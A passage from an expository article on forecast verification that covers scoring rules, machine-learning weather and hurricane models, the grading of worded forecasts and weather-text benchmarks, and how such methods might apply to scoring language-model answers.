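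The same position error increases squared error more for small features than for large ones. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives a formula for the squared error of a misplaced wave. The formula implies that misplacing a ripple with a 200 km wavelength by 50 km produces twice the squared error of leaving it out. For a wave 8,000 km long, the same displacement produces less than 1% of the squared error of leaving it out.

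Subich and colleagues changed the training score to remove this incentive. Their version separately penalizes the wrong amount of variation at each scale and variation in the wrong place, so a model can't reduce the second penalty by flattening its forecast. They trained GraphCast further with the new score. The original model's five-day forecasts had lost at least a quarter of the real variation (measured as energy) at wavelengths below about 1,250 km. The retrained model's variation was realistic down to about 160 km and too large below that. These two limits use different criteria, so the improvement is hard to express as a ratio. The retrained model located tropical cyclones as accurately as before but no longer made them progressively weaker as the forecast went on.

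An ensemble can avoid blurring without a special score. In the two-gauge example, half the members can put the whole storm at A and half at B. The expected CRPS, summed over both gauges, is then 10 mm, compared with 20 mm for any of the three single forecasts in the table.

But scoring each gauge separately can't detect whether each member makes sense as a whole. An ensemble in which half the members have storms at both gauges and half have none would also score 10 mm, because it gives the same probabilities at each gauge. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained a Google DeepMind model on this kind of location-by-location CRPS and found that it still captured how weather at different places is related. The score didn't require this, so the result is useful evidence about the model's design. Scoring a chatbot's claims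 one at a time has the same limitation, since two claims can each have a sensible probability and still contradict each other.

### Credit for near misses

Neighborhood methods reduce the double penalty by accepting forecasts that are close enough. One such method treats the grid cells around a rain gauge as members of an ensemble. Suppose 20 mm falls on a gauge, and the forecast has no rain in the gauge's own cell, 20 mm in the cell on one side, and none in the cell on the other. If only the gauge's own cell is compared with the gauge, the forecast misses by 20 mm, the same as a forecast with no rain anywhere. Treating the three cells as an ensemble gives a fair CRPS of 6.7 mm.

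Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, used this method to compare GraphCast with HRRR, a US physics-based model. HRRR's grid cells are 3 km wide, so about 63 fit into one GraphCast cell. The test covered 973 runs of each model from January 2022 to August 2024, with forecasts of six-hour rainfall up to two days ahead. To study heavy rain without selecting only the days when it fell, Loveday and Hertneky also computed a version of the CRPS that counts only thresholds above each location's 99th percentile.

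| Comparison | All rainfall | Heavy rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| Single grid cells | HRRR better for the first 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast better throughout |
| Neighborhoods of equal size | HRRR better throughout | HRRR better at short lead times only |

GraphCast's lead on heavy rain in single cells is surprising, because it predicted heavy rain much less often than the gauges recorded it. HRRR's forecasts matched the recorded amounts closely overall, but they often put the rain in slightly the wrong place and so incurred the double penalty. Larger neighborhoods improved HRRR's scores on heavy rain more than GraphCast's.

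Loveday and Hertneky also corrected each model's typical biases and measured how well it could distinguish heavy rain from lighter rain. HRRR did better six hours ahead, and GraphCast did slightly better from 24 hours on, although the later differences were not statistically significant for the larger neighborhoods. A forecaster who knows that GraphCast underestimates downpours could still learn a lot from its forecasts.

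### Comparing models fairly

Many comparisons of weather models use Google Research's *WeatherBench 2*, a public benchmark that scores single forecasts by root mean squared error and ensembles by CRPS. Google Research cautions that no single measure captures everything users need. Squared error may also be unfair to physics-based models, because developers can train machine-learning models directly to minimize it but can't optimize physics-based models in the same way.

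Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, propose a measure of how much information a model's outputs contain, whatever scale they are on. They take the model's past forecasts and outcomes and find the probability forecasts with the best continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), on the condition that a higher model output never leads to a lower forecast. The CRPS of these probability forecasts is the new measure. In a simulation, they issued the mean, the median and the 90th percentile of the same distributions as forecasts. The root mean squared error was 7.58 for the mean and 12.46 for the 90th percentile, but the new measure was 3.52 for all three because they contained the same information.

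On WeatherBench 2 data for 2020, GraphCast beat both ECMWF's leading single forecast and Pangu-Weather on this measure when all three started from the same data. It did so for pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time from one to ten days. When the models started from different data, the temperature rankings depended on which of two reconstructions of the weather the forecasts were scored against.

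This measure removes the advantage of training on the test score, but a blurred forecast can still have an advantage. On stormy days, the blurred forecast in the earlier example gives 10 mm at both gauges, which distinguishes those days from dry ones. A sharp forecast that places the storm at the wrong gauge gives 0 mm where the storm hits, just as it would on a dry day. Gneiting and colleagues also note that their measure covers one variable at one place and time, so it can't be used to test whether a whole weather map is consistent.

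In *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) leave open whether training and testing a model on the same score is circular. Gneiting and colleagues consider this much less of a problem for probability forecasts, because the same ideal forecast is optimal under every strictly proper score. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since proper scores can still rank imperfect forecasts differently.

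### Accuracy and realism

Ben-Bouallègue of ECMWF distinguishes three meanings of "realistic" as applied to forecasts. A forecast may be close to what happened on a particular day, which is tested by verification. It may have the same statistics as real weather over many days, which is tested by diagnostic checks such as comparing how much forecasts and observations vary. Or it may obey the laws of physics. He calls the test for this "falsification", a term borrowed from the philosopher Karl Popper, and rejects any forecast that breaks those laws. For example, GraphCast can predict negative rainfall, which is physically impossible, and Loveday and Hertneky had to reset such values to zero.

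A forecast that matched the weather perfectly would be realistic in all three ways, but a forecast can obey physics and still be inaccurate. When a forecast is imperfect, realism and accuracy can also conflict. In Subich's formula with a correlation of 0.6, restoring the full variation makes the forecast look more like real weather but raises its squared error from 0.64 to 0.80. This conflict disappears when probability forecasts are judged with proper scores, because better calibration improves the score.

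Generative weather models also sometimes produce what Ben-Bouallègue calls hallucinations, features that are statistically plausible but that anyone who understands the weather would recognize as wrong. Scores that don't account for physics usually miss these, so experts have to look at individual forecasts. Bröcker and colleagues give the example of rain over deserts, which skilled people typically find by looking at maps.

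A realistic forecast in one test is also weaker evidence for a machine-learning model than for a physics-based one. Developers build balances such as the conservation of mass into physics-based models, so if one fails, they know there is an error in the design or the code. A machine-learning model has to learn these balances from data, and it may reproduce them in common situations but fail in rare ones. Most evaluations cover at most a few years, so they include few rare situations. Bröcker and colleagues describe a study of Storm Ciarán, which hit the UK and Europe in November 2023. The machine-learning models generally got the storm's track right but not the strength of its winds, and they represented its smaller structures poorly.

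More than 200 specialists discussed these problems at a workshop in October 2025. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025), a report from the UN's weather agency, the WMO, a main conclusion was that scores now influence how models are developed as well as how they are judged. Some scores lead to forecasts that are too smooth, and others to forecasts with too much rain. After the workshop, researchers planned a joint comparison of machine-learning and physics-based models on a shared dataset. The comparison is intended to keep training data out of the tests, and it includes physical checks, extreme events and neglected regions such as Africa and South Asia.

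### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricanes test a model's accuracy at two scales. Wind patterns thousands of kilometers across steer the storm, while its strength depends on processes near its core. A model that blurs small features can therefore predict the track well and the intensity badly. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that ECMWF's machine-learning model did well on track in 2025 but worse than a simple climatology on intensity. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to about a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 storms. The correction doesn't yet apply to the ensemble.

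Google DeepMind's model has done well on both. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the US National Hurricane Center's review of the 2025 season, compared it with the official forecasts. In the Atlantic, the model's track forecasts were slightly better up to three days ahead, and its intensity forecasts had about the same skill at most lead times. In the eastern Pacific, its track forecasts were better from two to five days ahead. The Center began using machine-learning models in its operations that year, so the official forecasts partly reflect such models' predictions.

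The lead was larger in 2026. In Lowry's results through September 6 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, the model's track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official ones at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones and less accurate than those from a method that combines several models and corrects their biases. These results cover only part of the season and include no Atlantic hurricanes, because the first one formed in October. That hurricane, Isaias, is only one case, but *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the Google DeepMind model correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models initially pointed to southeastern Louisiana.

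Average error also doesn't measure how consistent forecasts are from one to the next, which matters to users. Lowry notes that the model's early forecasts for Hurricane Lowell were more accurate overall than the official ones but changed much more between updates. The Hurricane Center deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials plan evacuations around them.

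The 2025 comparison used the average of the model's ensemble, so it didn't test the probabilities. If half the members forecast landfall in Louisiana and half in Florida, the average track would run between the two, where no member predicted the storm would go. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports better forecasts, both single and probabilistic, for storms from 2023 and 2024, with three-day forecasts about as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones. The company now runs 1,000 members per storm instead of 50, which makes rare dangers more likely to appear in the ensemble. An outcome with a 1% chance has about a 40% chance of appearing among 50 members but will almost certainly appear among 1,000.

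### From temperatures to sentences

A language model's answer is like one member of an ensemble. If a chatbot dates roof tiles to 1965, an evaluator can check the date, but can't tell from one answer whether the model would give that date almost every time or only one time in three. Repeating the question many times would show how often the model gives that date, but not whether its uncertainty is justified.

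Language models also tend to fail differently from the early weather models. Training on squared error pushed GraphCast toward vague averages, while a language model can produce a precise, fluent date that is wrong. Fluency shows that an answer resembles real text, not that it is true, so it is closer to Ben-Bouallègue's second kind of realism than to his first. Falsification still works for some of these errors. An evaluator who doesn't know when a roof was built can still reject the claim that it was built in 1965 with tiles first sold in 1980. But many false dates are consistent with everything else the evaluator knows, so this check misses them.

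The greatest difficulty in applying these methods to text is defining the distance between two answers. The CRPS uses distance to measure both error and spread, which works for temperatures because 20°C is clearly closer to 21°C than to 25°C. Rank histograms also need an order, which sentences don't have. Researchers can put a different distance into the CRPS formula, as kernel scores for text do, but they first have to decide which answers are close. Similar wording isn't enough, since "the tiles contain asbestos" and "the tiles contain no asbestos" differ by one word but have opposite meanings.

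Even a distance based on meaning would depend on what the reader wants to know. Dating a roof to 1975 instead of 1965 may be a small error for someone writing a history of the house. But if the manufacturer stopped using asbestos in 1970, the same error is serious for someone about to drill into the tiles. Loveday and Hertneky had to choose how many kilometers off a forecast could be, and that choice changed which model ranked higher, but the kilometer itself was already defined.

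## Meteorology's attempts to grade worded forecasts

Meteorologists also have to grade free text, because forecasters write phrases such as "scattered showers in the west" as well as numbers. In 2005 the Royal Meteorological Society commissioned a study of the quality of commercial weather forecasts in the UK. In *Quality of Weather Forecasts*, Mailier, Jolliffe and Stephenson (2006) found suitable ways to assess nearly every type of numerical forecast, but judged worded forecasts virtually impossible to verify with complete objectivity. Their survey drew only 34 responses, but it showed that companies still commonly sold worded forecasts.

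### What "windy in the northwest later" could mean

There is one exception to this verdict. A verifier can check a worded forecast if a technical definition lies behind it. Mailier and colleagues suggest that "windy in the northwest later" could mean that the mean wind speed at a particular station will exceed a stated threshold at some time in a 12-hour period. The verifier then only has to look up the wind record. (The abstract of their later journal article, *Assessing and reporting the quality of commercial weather forecasts* (2008), leaves out this exception and simply states that worded forecasts "cannot be assessed objectively".)

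Forecasters may not have a technical definition of a phrase in mind, and the public would probably find one off-putting. An assessor then has to decide what the phrase meant. Mailier and colleagues point out that it may be windy everywhere, or windy later but even windier earlier. They think the assessor could reasonably call the forecast good, poor or something in between in either case.

Graders could interpret a forecast that winds will reach 20 mph later in the northwest in different ways. One might check only whether the wind there reaches 20 mph later in the day. A second might take "later" to mean that the wind will pick up, and a third might take "in the northwest" to mean that it will be windier there than elsewhere.

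| What happened | Northwest, earlier | Northwest, later | Elsewhere, later | Reaches 20 mph? | Picks up? | Windier than elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind arrives in the northwest only | 10 mph | 25 mph | 10 mph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wind arrives everywhere | 10 mph | 25 mph | 25 mph | Yes | Yes | No |
| A gale dies down | 35 mph | 25 mph | 10 mph | Yes | No | Yes |
| A light breeze gets up | 5 mph | 15 mph | 5 mph | No | Yes | Yes |

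Each grader marks the forecast correct on three of the four days, but they disagree about which three. A grader who requires all three conditions marks it correct on only one day, and one who chooses a reading after seeing the weather can mark it correct on all four. This matters commercially because, as Mailier and colleagues point out, forecasts are usually assessed by the companies that sell them.

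A technical definition also has to match what the instruments can record. Jolliffe and Stephenson make this point in their textbook *Forecast Verification* (2012) about Finley's tornado forecasts, which covered whole districts although his records covered only what people at the reporting stations saw. Similarly, one wind gauge can test a forecast only for its own location, not for the whole northwest.

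Mailier and colleagues advise forecasters to avoid qualitative terms wherever they can, and users to be skeptical of any claim that worded forecasts have skill. They don't want to ban such forecasts, since some users value them. Chatbot developers can't easily avoid qualitative terms, because people mostly ask chatbots for prose, so the two partial remedies that Mailier and colleagues describe are more useful to them.

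### Comparing a forecast with its opposite

Wright and Flood proposed the first remedy in 1973. The assessor writes an "anti-forecast", which is roughly the opposite of the forecast, and compares both with the weather that occurred. For "windy in the northwest later", the anti-forecast might be "calm in the northwest later". If the forecast has any merit, it should fit the weather much better than its opposite does.

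Comparing the grades for a forecast and its opposite helps to control for generous graders. An assessor who accepts almost anything as "windy" may also accept the same afternoon as "calm", in which case the forecaster gets no credit. The comparison also exposes phrases that are too vague to have an opposite. For example, "breezy at times" and "calm at times" could both describe most days.

But somebody still has to write the opposite forecast, and it could be written in several ways. "Calm in the northwest later" reverses the wind, "windy in the northwest at first" reverses the timing, and "windy in the southeast later" reverses the place. On the day when the gale dies down, the original forecast is clearly better than the first and third, but arguably worse than the second.

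The opposite forecast is also easy to beat. Mailier and colleagues describe it as a baseline with negative skill, meaning it should do worse than a forecast with no skill. If the northwest is windy on 70% of days, a forecaster who writes "windy" every day will beat "calm" about 70% of the time without knowing anything about the particular day. The comparison doesn't account for the base rate, so it has the same weakness as Finley's percentage.

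### Comparing it with forecasts for other days

The second remedy uses a baseline that should have no skill. The assessor checks today's weather against today's forecast and against at least one forecast for an unrelated day, such as the same date a year earlier. The measure of skill is how often the forecast for the right day seems to fit better. Jolliffe and Jolliffe tried two variants of this method in 1997.

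Guessing would pick the right forecast 50% of the time if each comparison included one forecast for the wrong day, and 20% of the time if it included four. A forecaster who writes "windy" every day, or "sunny spells and scattered showers" all summer, gets no credit, because the forecasts being compared are identical and the assessor can only guess. The method therefore controls for the base rate and for vagueness. It also controls for the assessor's generosity, which applies equally to all the forecasts compared.

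The test needs a reasonable number of comparisons. In 100 independent comparisons with one wrong-day forecast each, guessing would give 50 correct choices on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so 60 correct choices would be fairly good evidence of skill, while 53 would be almost no evidence.

The result also depends on which wrong days are used. A July forecast is easy to reject in January, so using one would reward the forecaster for knowing the season. A forecast for the previous day is much harder to reject because weather often persists. The assessor shouldn't know which forecast belongs to which day.

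Mailier and colleagues caution that neither remedy removes subjectivity. If one forecast gets the wind right and the rain wrong, and the other does the opposite, two assessors may choose differently. The second remedy also can't detect a consistent bias. A forecaster who writes "gale" before every breezy day and "breezy" before every calm one is always wrong, but an assessor could still match the forecasts to the right days. In probability forecasting terms, the method measures something like resolution, not calibration.

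### A baseline for vague model text

The same method could show whether a language model's vague text contains any specific information. Suppose a model writes a short assessment of each of 100 roofs from the owners' descriptions, and surveyors then inspect the roofs. For each roof, a grader reads the surveyor's findings and two of the model's assessments, one written for that roof and one for another, and picks the assessment that better fits the findings.

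If the model gives every owner the same advice, that older roofs may contain asbestos and a sample may be worth testing, the grader will be right about half the time. Every statement may be true, and the model could get full marks if correct claims were counted, but it gets no credit under this comparison. If the grader picks the right assessment for 70 of the 100 roofs, the skill score is (70 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 0.4. This method doesn't require anyone to split the text into claims or decide what "may" means.

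The evaluator should remove anything the model copied from the question before the assessment is graded. If an owner mentions a slate porch and the model repeats this, the grader can match the assessment to the roof even if the model added no information of its own. The two roofs should also be similar. Telling a Victorian terrace from a new bungalow is easy, so pairing them would create the same false skill as pooling wet and dry regions.

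Even then, the score wouldn't measure accuracy. An assessment with one correct detail and three invented ones might fit the findings better than a vague but entirely true one, so the evaluator would still have to count errors separately. A model would also get no credit when the correct answer is the same for every roof.

### Agreement with a human forecaster

Researchers have recently started testing whether language models can write forecasts in prose. *AFDBench* (Singh, Luitel and colleagues, 2026) and *SynopticBench* (Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal, 2026) use Area Forecast Discussions, in which US National Weather Service forecasters explain the reasoning behind their forecasts. *WeatherSyn* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses expert-written forecast reports for American cities.

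| Benchmark | Human texts | What the model receives | What its text is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFDBench | 7,732 discussions from 13 offices | A computer forecast for one point in time | The human discussion and the computer forecast |
| SynopticBench | About 1.37 million discussions from 117 offices | A chart of the average computer forecast for the next 48 hours | The human discussion |
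| WeatherSyn | 7,636 reports for 31 cities | Maps of the current weather | The expert's report |

The three mostly measure agreement between two forecasts. None compares the text with the weather that followed, so none is verification in the meteorologists' sense. If the human forecasts a high of 40°F, the model forecasts 45°F and the temperature reaches 46°F, the model loses marks for differing from the human forecast, even though its own was more accurate.

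Professional forecasts are usually good, so agreement with them is some evidence of quality, but it can't show that a model is better than the forecaster. This limitation already matters in practice because Google DeepMind's model has beaten the official hurricane track forecasts at several lead times. A text that accurately reported the model's predictions would lose marks wherever they differed from the official forecast.

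The AFDBench benchmark has three measures. Met-Align is the share of the two- and three-digit numbers in the human discussion that also appear in the model's. Style-Align is the equivalent for 11 professional terms, such as "trough" and "advection". Input-Grounding compares the model's text with the computer forecast that the model received, averaging three checks: whether the text contains a number close to the forecast temperature, gives the right wind direction, and correctly identifies high or low pressure.

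Met-Align is a weak measure of accuracy because it matches numbers regardless of what they refer to. "Gusts to 40 mph" in one text matches "highs near 40" in the other. It also doesn't penalize extra numbers, so a model could score 100% by listing every number from 10 to 999.

Singh and colleagues trained a small language model with rewards for matching the computer forecast and for using professional headings and vocabulary. They then tested it on 1,033 discussions from the Boston and Morristown, Tennessee, offices, which they had excluded from training. Style-Align rose from 0.318 to 0.619 and Input-Grounding from 0.881 to 0.940, but Met-Align stayed at about 14%. They attribute the lack of improvement in Met-Align to the input, which covers one point in time, while human discussions cover several days.

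The gains are less impressive than they look, because the rewards covered nearly the same things as the measures that improved. Singh and colleagues raise the possibility that the model mentions many temperatures, which makes it likely that one will be close enough. Its high Input-Grounding at the two new offices doesn't rule this out, though they take it as a sign that the model interprets the data, because mentioning many temperatures would work at any office. They also didn't ask forecasters to assess the texts.

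Input-Grounding is still useful because it separates the writer's errors from those of the computer forecast. If the computer predicts 68°F and the actual temperature is 60°F, a text that says 68°F is faithful to its source but wrong about the weather. Similarly, an evaluator could check a chatbot's summary against its source document, but this would not show whether the document is correct.

SynopticBench, by Higgins and colleagues, uses another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare each generated discussion with the human one and score it from 0 to 1. The prompt calls the human discussion the "ground truth", although it is itself a forecast. SynopticBench also introduces SPACE, a score based on the pressure systems mentioned in each text and the locations given for them. SPACE multiplies the share of mentioned systems that match between the two texts by a measure of how similar the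 balance of highs and lows is among the matches. In one example, two of four mentions matched and both were highs, so the score was 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

SPACE can detect serious errors that measures of shared wording miss. For Columbia, South Carolina, the human discussion described a ridge of high pressure, while a model described a trough of low pressure over the southeastern states. SPACE gave this a zero, but the wording measures gave it almost the same score as a case in which the model had the right system in the right place. The model also made up an inch of snow, which SPACE missed because it checked only pressure systems.

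The study's baselines are its most informative part. One is a real human discussion from the same office and month but a randomly chosen date, similar to Jolliffe and Jolliffe's forecast for the wrong day. Another is the output of a language model that was not given the charts.

| Text | Model judge | SPACE, one office | SPACE, all offices together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
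| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on the discussions | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Human discussion for the wrong date | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 without the charts | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

When Higgins and colleagues pooled all the offices, human-written discussions for the wrong date scored higher than every model, so a high pooled score shows little more than knowledge of typical weather. In the scores for single offices, all four models trained on the discussions beat this wrong-date baseline, while Gemini 3.1 Pro only equaled it. This suggests that the trained models conveyed something about the particular day.

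This baseline isn't quite fair to the models, because forecasters know which places and systems their colleagues usually mention. Jolliffe and Jolliffe's method would avoid this by using the model's own discussion of a different day as the baseline.

The judge's scores are harder to trust. Llama 3.2 scored about 0.26 both with and without the charts, so its score barely depended on the weather. The judge and the model it scored highest are also both versions of Gemini, and similarities between them may account for some of the lead.

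WeatherSyn, by Zheng and colleagues, comes closest to grading individual statements. A language model extracts claims from each report under eight headings, including temperature, wind and fronts, and assigns each claim to a category. Researchers split answers on other subjects into claims in a similar way. The score is F1, which combines the share of the graded model's claims that match the expert's with the share of the expert's claims that the graded model made. The extraction step is fairly reliable, with an F1 of 94% on 1,292 hand-checked reports.

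Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.60, and the best version of a much smaller model that Zheng and colleagues trained for the task scored 0.59. Four language models ranked the smaller model first for factual consistency 33% of the time, and Gemini 24% of the time. After three human experts corrected these rankings, each model came first 29% of the time. The experts started from the language models' rankings, so their judgments weren't fully independent.

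Zheng and colleagues told every model which headings the expert had covered for each day. Without that list, their own model covered the expert's headings only 16% of the time, compared with 94% with it. Fixing the headings prevents a model from padding its report with easy claims. But it also gives the model information about the weather, because a request to discuss fronts implies that there is one.

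It can also give guessing a high score. Cold fronts make up 81% of the claims about fronts. If each case has one correct category and the test reports have the same mix, a model that always answered "cold front" would have a weighted F1 of about 0.73. The highest score for fronts in the main results was 0.48. Those results don't include a constant answer as a baseline, so they can't show whether the models had more skill with fronts than a constant forecast of "no tornado" had with tornadoes in Finley's case.

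The models' scores also fell between the first and fourth days of the forecast, for example from 0.39 to 0.35 for one model's temperature claims. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the growing uncertainty of longer forecasts. This is plausible, but the expert's forecast also becomes less accurate with time, and the score doesn't separate the model's errors from the expert's. They could have done so using ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which supplied the maps and also covers the following four days. They would only have needed to define how much wind counts as "windy", which is the technical definition that Mailier and colleagues asked for.

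### Testing a text by its use

Another approach is to add a forecaster's text to a statistical forecast and test whether the forecast becomes more accurate, as it should if the text contains information about the coming weather. This avoids the question of what the words mean. Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity*, using the discussions that the US National Hurricane Center issues for each storm. Unlike the three benchmarks, their study scores predictions against the recorded strength of the storms.

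Azizi and colleagues used 637 storms from 2002 to 2023 in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. The statistical models predicted how much a storm's maximum wind would change in 24 hours from 13 measurements of the storm and its surroundings. A language model converted each discussion into a list of numbers, which other models could use as additional inputs. The team trained the models on storms up to 2019, tuned them on the next two seasons, and tested them on 2022 and 2023.

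In their main test, which averaged five neural networks, adding the discussions reduced the average error by 10%, from 9.89 to 8.90 knots. The improvement held up when they resampled whole storms, which matters because successive forecasts for one storm are not independent. With gradient-boosted trees, another common method, the error fell by only about 4%, from 9.88 to 9.49 knots. The trees had an error of 10.79 knots using the discussions alone, compared with 13.76 for always predicting the average change, so the text clearly contained information. How much it added depended on the model.

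The improvement doesn't measure the forecasters' judgment alone. They issued nearly all the discussions three hours after the measurements, so they had newer observations. They could also draw on satellite images and computer forecasts that the 13 measurements don't cover. Azizi and colleagues removed the table of official forecasts from the end of each discussion, but the remaining prose may still state predicted wind speeds. They warn against treating the result as an estimate of how much the discussions would help real-time forecasting.

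This kind of test suits vague language because the statistical model learns from past outcomes what a forecaster's words tend to mean. If "windy later" usually comes before winds of 25 mph, the phrase is useful whether or not anyone has defined it. But a forecaster who always wrote "weakening" before storms got stronger would do just as well in this test, like Forecaster D, whose probabilities were the reverse of what they should have been. A good result therefore shows that a text is informative to a model trained on thousands of similar texts, but people who take the words at face value might still be misled.

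Researchers could test a language model's discussions in the same way, by substituting them for the human ones and comparing the errors. They could also use this method outside meteorology if they had enough measured outcomes. With laboratory results for several thousand roofs, they could predict asbestos from each building's age and location, then see whether adding a chatbot's assessment improved the predictions for new roofs. This would measure the value of the assessments as a group, but not whether a particular homeowner should believe theirs.

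## Scoring rules designed for text

The tests in the previous section start with a text and compare it with the weather. Some researchers have instead started with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe, and tried to apply it to text. Such a rule needs a set of possible outcomes fixed in advance. For text, the outcome could be an exact string of words, a degree of similarity to a reference answer, or a verdict on each item in a list of points.

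### Scoring the exact words

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picking one and repeating. Developers first train it on existing text by maximizing the log score of each next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text, so the tokens' log scores add up to the text's log score. This score is strictly proper, so the model does best by giving each text the probability with which people write it.

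According to *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), the log score is the only strictly proper score that depends solely on the probability of the text that was written. The Brier score also requires the probability of every other possible text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 words. The paper presents a way to train language models with the Brier score despite this obstacle. However, a Brier score for text still treats two wordings of the same fact as different outcomes.

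If each text has one meaning, its log score splits into two parts:

log P(text) = log P(meaning) + log P(wording, given the meaning)

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question about the age of a roof. The table gives its log score when a surveyor's report, used as the reference, contains each of them:

| Reference | Model's probability | Log score | Part due to meaning | Part due to wording |
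|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Built around 1965" | 60% | −0.51 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| "From the mid-sixties" | 20% | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.39 |
| "Built around 1985" | 20% | −1.61 | −1.61 | 0 |

The first two references mean the same thing, and the model gave that date a probability of 80%. But if the surveyor happens to write "from the mid-sixties", the model scores no better than if the roof dated from 1985, a date to which it gave a low probability.

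Wording can also reverse the ranking of two models. A model that is 90% sure of the right date but divides that probability evenly among ten wordings scores −2.41, while a model that is only 50% sure but puts all of that on the wording the surveyor uses scores −0.69. The mathematics is sound, since the surveyor's wording is part of what the model is predicting, and developers want models to learn how people write. But the score doesn't measure how much a model knows about roofs. Truth affects it only through what people write, so if 30% of the reference texts repeat a myth, a model gets the best expected score by giving the myth a probability of 30%.

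Wu and Hartline (2024) point out in *Elicitation GPT* that this kind of scoring ranks "I don't know" below wrong answers because the phrase is rare in the training data.

### Scoring by similarity

The log score also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Some models don't have them in a usable form. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) trains a model with continuous outputs whose likelihood can't be calculated, so it replaces the log score with another strictly proper score.

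Kernel scores avoid the problem by using only samples of the model's answers. In *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, Gruber and Buettner (2024) define the score as

S = E k(X, X′) − 2E k(X, y)

Here X and X′ are independent answers from the model, y is the reference answer, and k is a measure of similarity, called a kernel. Lower scores are better. The first term penalizes certainty by raising the score when the model's answers resemble each other. The second term lowers the score when they resemble the reference. The continuous ranked probability score for ensembles has the same structure, with distance in place of similarity. Kernel scores are proper for any similarity measure that meets a technical condition, and they need only one reference answer per question. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber,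 2025) later made them part of a general theory that also covers images and audio.

The choice of k determines what the score rewards. If k is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, adding 1 to S gives the Brier score on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. The roof model then scores 0.24 if the surveyor writes "built around 1965" and 1.04 if the surveyor writes "from the mid-sixties", so the score still depends on wording. If k is 1 when two answers mean the same thing and 0 otherwise, the model scores 0.08 in both cases. An evaluator wants the score to depend on meaning in this way, but that requires a reliable method for recognizing when two answers mean the same thing.

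Researchers often use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with related content get similar numbers. Embeddings can miss a negation. In an example from Cao (2025), *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, the widely used embedding model e5-base-v2 gave the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.94 to a close paraphrase and 0.97 to its own negation.

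With those similarities, the kernel score would favor the false answer. For a model that always gives the same answer, S + 1 equals 2(1 − k), so a correct paraphrase of the reference would score 0.12 and a contradiction would score 0.06. The same problem occurs with sentences other than this headline. Cao tested several embedding models on sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent in meaning. On average, the original sentence was closer to its negation than to its paraphrase in about 23% of cases.

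A small calculation shows how much a missed negation weakens the score. Say that "the tiles contain asbestos" is true, that a model says so most of the time but says "the tiles contain no asbestos" in a fraction q of its answers, and that the two sentences have similarity s. Then

S + 1 = 2(1 − s)q²

This is the Brier score multiplied by 1 − s. If s is 0.97, a model that always gives the wrong answer is penalized by 0.06 instead of 2, and ordinary variation in wording could easily affect the score more than that. If s is 1, every model gets the same score. The score is still proper, because reporting the true probabilities never gives a worse expected score than reporting anything else, but it barely rewards accuracy when s is close to 1.

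Researchers can partly repair the embeddings. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that further training on artificial examples of negation and hedging significantly improved an embedding model's results on negation tests, while its results on general tests remained comparable.

Gruber and Buettner tested one part of the kernel score, the kernel entropy −E k(X, X′), on question answering. It is high when a model's answers to a question differ from one another. They used OPT, a family of open language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and drew 20 answers to each of 7,983 CoQA questions and 10 answers to each of 17,943 TriviaQA questions. In almost all cases, low kernel entropy predicted correct answers better than the alternatives they tried, one of which groups answers by meaning.

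Another version uses no embeddings and compares answers by their shared two-token sequences. For the largest model on CoQA, a correct answer had lower entropy than a wrong one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An older measure of shared wording reached 64%.

These results concern entropy as a warning sign, not the kernel score itself. Entropy ignores the reference answer, so a model that always gives the same false date has the lowest possible entropy. The test was also poorly suited to detecting missed negations, because it counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference exceeded 0.3. "The tiles contain no asbestos" would pass with an overlap of 0.89 if the reference were "the tiles contain asbestos". However, short factual answers rarely depend on a "not", and earlier researchers found that this rule agreed with human graders on 89% of CoQA answers and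 96% of TriviaQA answers.

Kernel scores have another limitation for chatbots. They assess the spread of a model's answers over many attempts, but a user normally reads one answer. A model that replies "there's a 70% chance that the tiles contain asbestos" every time produces identical samples, so it is scored as if it were completely certain.

### Scoring a list of points

Wu and Hartline score the content of a single text. They developed their method, ElicitationGPT, for university courses in which students review each other's homework. An instructor reviews some of the same homework, and the method scores a student's review against the instructor's. It has five steps:

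1. A language model reads the instructor's reviews of several submissions to one assignment and extracts a list of points, such as "the base case is missing".
2. It records whether each instructor review agrees or disagrees with each point. The share that agree is the point's base rate.
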